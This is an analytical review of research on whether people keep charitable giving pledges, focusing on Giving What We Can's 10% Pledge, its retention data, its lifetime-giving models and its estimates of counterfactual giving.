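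Publicity is the other obvious way to make breaking a promise unpleasant, and Giving What We Can relies on it. In another experiment, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia varied what the 20 or so other students in a session would learn. When the others would learn only who had agreed to give in the first week, the share who agreed did not rise, and the share who gave in the second week fell by 14 percentage points. When the others would also learn the second decision, first-week agreement rose by 11 points but second-week giving stayed the same. A public list of pledgers is like the first arrangement because it shows who signed but not who paid. The comparison is loose, partly because students also learned how the others had answered, which may have discouraged some of them.

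### Doorsteps and direct debits

Outside the laboratory, people break promises to charity at similar rates. In *Promises Undone*, Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018) studied a door-to-door collection for the Danish Refugee Council in Copenhagen. Householders could give cash, pay by mobile phone on the spot, or promise to pay by phone later. Of the 327 who promised, about two thirds never paid. Fosgaard told the University of Copenhagen (2022) that people want to look like kind-hearted donors but would prefer not to pay.

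The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer collector one of three sets of instructions. The first group did not ask householders for an amount, and 23% of the promised gifts arrived. The second group asked householders how much they would give, and 29% arrived. The third group also wrote the amount on a flyer, signed it and handed it over, and 36% arrived. Only the difference between the first and third groups comes near statistical significance. The average amount received per promise, counting gifts that never came as zero, was 16, 22 and 23 kroner respectively (100 kroner was worth about €13), and those differences could easily be due to chance.

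Fosgaard and Soetevent had expected a firmer promise to make people more careful about what they promised. In their model, a donor who would like to give *v* but has promised *p* ends up giving (*v* + *rp*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* measures how much it hurts to fall short. Someone who wants to give 50 kroner and has promised 100 gives 50 if *r* is zero, 75 if *r* is 1, and close to 100 if *r* is very large. Knowing this, people should promise less when *r* is high. The average promise was indeed lower when written down (57 kroner) than when spoken (85 kroner).

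When collectors asked people to name an amount, about 45% declined, and they gave less. Some of the apparent success of an explicit promise therefore comes from the kind of person willing to make one. The same problem affects any comparison between people who take a giving pledge and people who don't.

The householders who kept their promises did so almost immediately. Only five of the study's 361 phone payments, including those made on the spot, arrived after the day of the collection, and a one-week deadline made no difference. Most of the broken promises had effectively failed by the end of that day, too soon for anyone's values to have changed.

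Breman's *Give more tomorrow* (2011) had far better results with people who already gave to a charity every month. In two field trials, she asked donors to raise their monthly payment either immediately, in one month or in two months, and they agreed to larger increases when the start was in the future. In one trial, with 1,134 donors, a start two months away brought in 32% more on average than an immediate one. According to Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, virtually nobody had reversed or reduced the increase when Breman checked a year later.

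Breman's donors paid automatically unless they acted to stop, while the Copenhagen householders had to act in order to give. Pledgers with and without a standing order differ in the same way. The automatic payment can't fully explain Breman's results, since her donors had already shown that they liked giving. Her trials also compared a later start with an earlier one, so they don't measure how much a promise adds for someone who would have given anyway.

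### Choosing a penalty for oneself

People are poor judges of how strong a commitment device must be to make them keep their promises. Anett John (2018) tested this in *When Commitment Fails*, using savings accounts in the Philippines. The sample was 913 people on low incomes, according to an earlier account that John wrote as Anett Hofmann. A randomly selected group could open an account with weekly instalments and choose the goal, the date and the penalty. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, deducted the penalty and returned the rest.

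On average, people with access to the account saved much more than people without it. But 55% of those who opened one defaulted and paid the penalty, typically one to two days' wages. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. Branch and Mosenkis write in *Do You Know Your Future Self?* that neither attitudes to risk nor financial literacy predicted who would default. A penalty that is slightly too small leaves a saver worse off than no penalty, because she pays it and still misses her goal. Similarly, a pledger whose guilt is slightly too weak to make her give feels bad and gives nothing.

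Like the Philippine savers, many people who take up commitment devices fail to follow through. In the other studies John reviewed, often more than half did. The main exception was a group of workers in India who set themselves daily output targets, accepting half pay per unit if they missed, and met them 97% of the time. Branch and Mosenkis think the workers were using the contracts to keep from slipping below their normal output, and that commitments may be better at preserving a habit than at creating one. If so, someone who has given 10% for five years is much more likely to keep a pledge than a student who has never given, but the pledge would probably also change the long-time giver's behavior less.

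### What five dollars and a week can show

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to a giving pledge lasting several years or a lifetime. They showed how people respond when someone asks them for money, which a week is long enough to test. The results apply best to the student pledge drives of the mid-2010s, because a student facing a recruiter could escape an awkward moment by signing. People who find the form online after months of thought don't have to refuse anyone, so they should be less likely to make insincere promises.

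A week is too short to test value drift, because few students have a child, change career or lose touch with their friends in that time. It is also too short for a pledge to change how someone sees themselves, which is one of the main ways a pledge could work. A member who owes $200,000 over a career would be much more tempted to keep the money than a student who promised $5, but also much more ashamed to break the promise. So neither the 71% who backed out in San Diego nor the very low rate among Breman's donors predicts how many lifelong pledgers will back out.

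A charity could randomise invitations to pledge, much as John randomised access to the savings account, because it can't make anyone promise sincerely. It would find several thousand people interested in effective giving, invite half of them to pledge, and follow everyone's donations for years. It would have to compare the two whole groups, including invited people who declined and uninvited people who signed anyway. Suppose 20% of the invited group and 5% of the other group signed, and the invited group gave $150 more per person each year. If the invitation affected giving only by getting people to sign, pledging would have increased donations by $1,000 a year for each extra pledger. The charity would need donation records for everyone, including people who no longer answered its emails, but Giving What We Can cannot directly see what most of its own pledgers give.

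## What records and surveys show about pledgers who stop giving

Giving What We Can keeps a database of donations made through its website and donations pledgers report themselves. It can use this to calculate a recording rate, the share of pledgers with at least one recorded donation in a given year. Retention, the share still giving some years after signing, is harder to measure because reporting is optional. By the third year after signing, most pledgers record no donations. Limited evidence suggests that most of them have also stopped giving.

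### The first counts

Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* covered the 386 members who had joined before that year. Of these, 200 had recorded both their income and their donations for 2014. Among those 200, 157 had met the pledge, or 40.7% of all 386, and 43 had recorded donations too small to meet it. The organisation did not have enough data on the other 186, but 16 of them told staff they had kept the pledge without supplying full figures. Including them raised the known minimum to 173, or 45%.

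The review set the upper limit at 80%, the share of members with full records who had kept the pledge. The true rate would be that high only if members who reported nothing kept the pledge as often as members who reported everything. The same calculations for 2013 gave limits of 42% and 82%.

By late 2015 the organisation knew of only 22 members who had left, including three who had joined that year and realised within two months that they could not commit 10%. In its fundraising figures from this period, it assumed that 1.7% of members would leave each year and another 3.1% would go silent. At those rates, 78% of a group would still be in touch and giving after five years. Critics asked for figures by year of joining, because a fast-growing organisation has many new members who have had little time to stop giving, so its overall figures hide what happens to long-standing members.

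### Records by year of joining

Those figures now exist. For its 2023–2024 impact evaluation, Giving What We Can compiled tables that follow each year's new pledgers from the date they signed. The recording rates for every second year look like this:

| Signed in | Pledgers | First year | One year later | Two years later | Five years later | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 394 | 57% | 42% | 36% | 30% | 26% (after nine years) |
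| 2016 | 960 | 48% | 35% | 34% | 30% | 27% (after seven) |
| 2018 | 605 | 58% | 41% | 34% | 23% | 23% (after five) |
| 2020 | 1,018 | 71% | 51% | 42% | – | 37% (after three) |
| 2022 | 1,468 | 63% | 43% | – | – | 43% (after one) |

People who signed in 2020 were much more likely to record a gift in their first year than people who signed in 2016. One likely reason is that more new pledgers now donate through the website, which records gifts automatically. The 2020 signers were also older, with a median age of about 28 rather than 24, and the student pledge drives had ended. But most of the difference had disappeared three years after signing, when 37% of the 2020 signers and 33% of the 2016 signers recorded a gift.

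The largest drop comes within a year or so, which is early for value drift. Casual signing, weak will and forgetting to log gifts are more likely explanations. Similarly, most of the Copenhagen householders who promised to pay by phone either broke the promise immediately or kept it. Value drift would better explain the slower decline in later years.

In two ways, these rates overstate how well people keep the pledge. They leave out people who formally resigned, although few did. Only 103 pledges ended in 2023 and 2024 combined, while about 5,300 people who had signed before 2023 recorded no gift that year. The rates also count gifts of any size. Of the roughly 2,800 pledgers who recorded a gift in 2023, about 1,700 recorded less than $5,000. Those 1,700 people recorded around $1,700 on average, which would be 10% of a $17,000 income. Some of them were students or lived in poorer countries,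 and others had recorded only part of what they gave, but some had probably given less than they promised.

### Projecting a lifetime of giving

Giving What We Can's evaluation of 2020–2022, by Michael Townsend and Sjir Hoeijmakers, found that average recorded giving per pledger held steady or rose slightly over time, because those who stayed gave enough extra to make up for those who dropped out. In the 2016 group, the recording rate fell from 48% to 27% over seven years, but the average gift among those still recording rose from $6,600 to $10,600, so the average across the whole group fell only from about $3,200 to $2,900. Part of the rise in the average gift may have come from smaller donors dropping out, which raises the average even if nobody gives more.

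Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, reversed the earlier finding. With more data, he modelled the share of people recording gifts separately from the amount they gave. In recent groups the amount was fairly stable, at $8,491 a year, so average giving per pledger fell as people dropped out. For the share recording gifts *t* years after signing, he used this curve:

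P(t) = c + (y₀ − c)(1 − r)^t

Here *y₀* is the share of pledgers who record a gift in their first year, 59.4%, and *c* is the floor the curve falls towards, 27.8%. The gap between the recording rate and *c* shrinks each year by a proportion *r*, 48%. The curve therefore gives recording rates of about 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five.

Whitfield assumed that pledgers sign at about 30 and retire at 65. Adding up the yearly shares over those 35 years gives 10.4 years of recorded giving for the average pledger, or about $88,000. Someone who recorded $8,491 every year until retirement would give about $297,000.

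The floor accounts for 9.7 of the estimate's 10.4 years. If it were 20% instead, the lifetime figure would be about $66,000. The records behind the curve cover only eleven years, and the data for the last year come from 110 people. Every group that signed between 2014 and 2018 had already fallen below 27.8% by its latest year, and most were still falling by one to three percentage points a year. The latest declines may prove smaller, since pledgers often record gifts late. Whitfield acknowledged that the rate might keep falling but thought that rising gifts from those who stayed could offset this.

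### Whether silent pledgers still give

A pledger who records nothing may still be giving. To check, Whitfield surveyed a sample of pledgers that included 475 with no recorded gifts for 2023. Only 48 of the 475 replied. Of these, 20 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year, and 28 said the records were wrong. The 23 who corrected the amount reported giving about $4,800 on average.

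If those 48 were typical, more than half of the silent pledgers would have been giving, but people who have kept a promise are more willing to answer questions about it than people who have not. To check for this non-response bias, Whitfield emailed 50 of the silent pledgers who had ignored the first survey and also contacted 25 of them through LinkedIn. Six replied with a figure, and all six had given nothing to highly effective charities. Two others gave vaguer answers; one had donated but was unsure how much had gone to highly effective charities, and the other believed they had given to such charities.

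About 65% of people who had signed before 2023 recorded no gift that year. Whitfield estimated that only about 5% of this group had given, assuming that nobody who ignored the first survey had. Adding them to the 35% with recorded gifts means that about 40% of active pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. In the next paragraph he writes that 40% may not be giving, but his arithmetic implies that about 60% gave nothing to such charities.

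The estimate also depends heavily on the two vague answers. Counting one of them as a donor would raise the share of all pledgers who gave to about 47%, and counting both would raise it to about 53%. Even if the six who reported figures had been a random sample, up to 46% of the people they represented could have been giving. Whitfield thinks the true share of that group is much closer to zero, because donors would have been more eager to reply. That is reasonable, but eight people are too few to be sure, and 40% to 50% seems a fair estimate of the share of all pledgers who gave.

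The 35% figure for pledgers with recorded gifts may be too high. Pledgers can enter a recurring donation on their dashboard, and until recently the entry repeated until they cancelled it, so someone who stopped paying in 2020 would still have been recorded as giving in 2023. Recurring entries made up about 20% of the relevant pledge donations on record for 2023–2024, and pledgers with only recurring entries were much less likely to answer the survey. Forgotten entries also help to create the floor in the curve, because they did not lapse. A very preliminary analysis suggested that removing unconfirmed entries could lower lifetime recorded donations by 20% or more. The organisation now counts a recurring entry only if the pledger has confirmed it within the past twelve months.

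A year without giving does not break a pledge that covers lifetime income. Most of those who answered the follow-up said they intended to give in future or had no income in 2023. But pledgers who had abandoned the promise were probably the least likely to reply. If many silent pledgers were only postponing their giving, recording rates should rise as students find jobs and salaries grow. Among people who signed from 2014 onwards, the rates almost never rise, so any who resume do not outnumber those who stop.

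### Faster losses and better retention after a Trial Pledge

Giving What We Can's next evaluation, the *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, again found worse retention, with people dropping out of the 10% Pledge faster than it had estimated a year earlier. Its estimate of lifetime giving remained at about $100,000, including unrecorded gifts, because those who stayed gave more over time. The pledge is a percentage of income, so a member's gifts rise with their salary. Charities may therefore receive about as much as expected, but from fewer people, so the steady total is weak evidence of how well the average signer keeps the pledge.

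The evaluation also found much higher retention among people who had completed a Trial Pledge before taking the 10% Pledge. This was the main reason Giving What We Can raised its estimate of the value of a Trial Pledge from $2,000 to $5,000.

A trial may not make people better at keeping a lifelong promise. In Giving What We Can's earlier tables, 4,892 Trial Pledges that began between 2014 and 2023 had led to only 490 people with an active 10% Pledge. Those 490 had tried regular giving and chosen to continue, while most people who disliked it or could not afford it had presumably dropped out before taking the 10% Pledge. Requiring everyone to complete a trial might raise retention just by reducing the number who sign.

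### How much giving the pledge causes

Even a pledger who gives faithfully for thirty years may have been going to do so anyway. Counterfactual giving means donations that would not have happened without the pledge or the organisation behind it. Whitfield estimated it for a new 10% Pledge by adjusting the lifetime total in several steps:

| Step | Multiplier | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded gifts over 35 years | – | $88,199 |
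| Discount later gifts by 3.5% a year | – | $53,445 |
| Add unrecorded gifts | 114% | $60,960 |
| Keep gifts to highly effective charities | 77% | $47,192 |
| Keep gifts caused by Giving What We Can | 33% | $15,446 |

The discount reflects the idea that charities can do more with money they receive sooner. The 114% comes mainly from surveys that asked pledgers to correct their records. The 77% covers gifts to charities that Giving What We Can lists or an evaluator recommends, and to groups that promote effective giving. Only about half of pledge donations went to charities that Giving What We Can itself recommended. Whitfield also sorted donations by cause, including AI safety under reducing global catastrophic risk, along with threats such as pandemics and nuclear war.

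The final step makes the largest cut after discounting and rests on the weakest evidence. Surveys asked pledgers how much they would have given if they had never encountered Giving What We Can. Few people can answer that reliably, and some may credit the organisation out of politeness. Whitfield assumed that the organisation had half as much influence on people who did not reply as on those who did, and admitted that he had no strong reason for choosing half. Assuming a quarter instead would lower the overall figure from 33% to 26%.

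Earlier estimates varied just as much. In 2014 the organisation compared what members had pledged with what they said they would have given without it, and concluded that it had caused 51% of their donations. The surveys for the 2020–2022 evaluation gave a figure of 26%. Whitfield attributes the later rise partly to a better method and partly to chance, because a few large donors could strongly affect the results from the earlier, smaller samples.

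The question also measures the influence of the whole organisation, including its charity recommendations and community, not just the pledge. About 15% of pledgers who said Giving What We Can had influenced their giving did not mention the pledge as a reason. The organisation credits $10,000 of each pledge's $15,000 to getting someone to sign and $5,000 to supporting them afterwards, a split that Whitfield calls subjective.

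Larger donors generally credited Giving What We Can with less of their giving. Excluding major donors, the survey respondents who gave most attributed about 40% of their donations to it, while those who gave less attributed between 55% and 70%. Major donors attributed an estimated 14%, after adjusting for people who did not reply. Two respondents who gave an average of more than $1 million a year said it had made no difference to their giving, but by the 2025 evaluation, several pledgers giving at that level said it affected how much they gave. The general pattern makes sense because a wealthy person who already plans to give their fortune away has less need of a pledge than a graduate in a first job.

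Comparing pledgers with non-pledgers avoids asking people what they would have given without the pledge. In the 2018 EA Survey, an online questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, the median Giving What We Can member had given 10% of their income and the median non-member 2.2%. But people who sign are likely to be more generous already, and pledgers who have lost interest in effective altruism are unlikely to fill in a survey about it. The 10% median is also hard to reconcile with records in which most pledgers give nothing. The gap of almost eight percentage points therefore probably overstates what the pledge adds.
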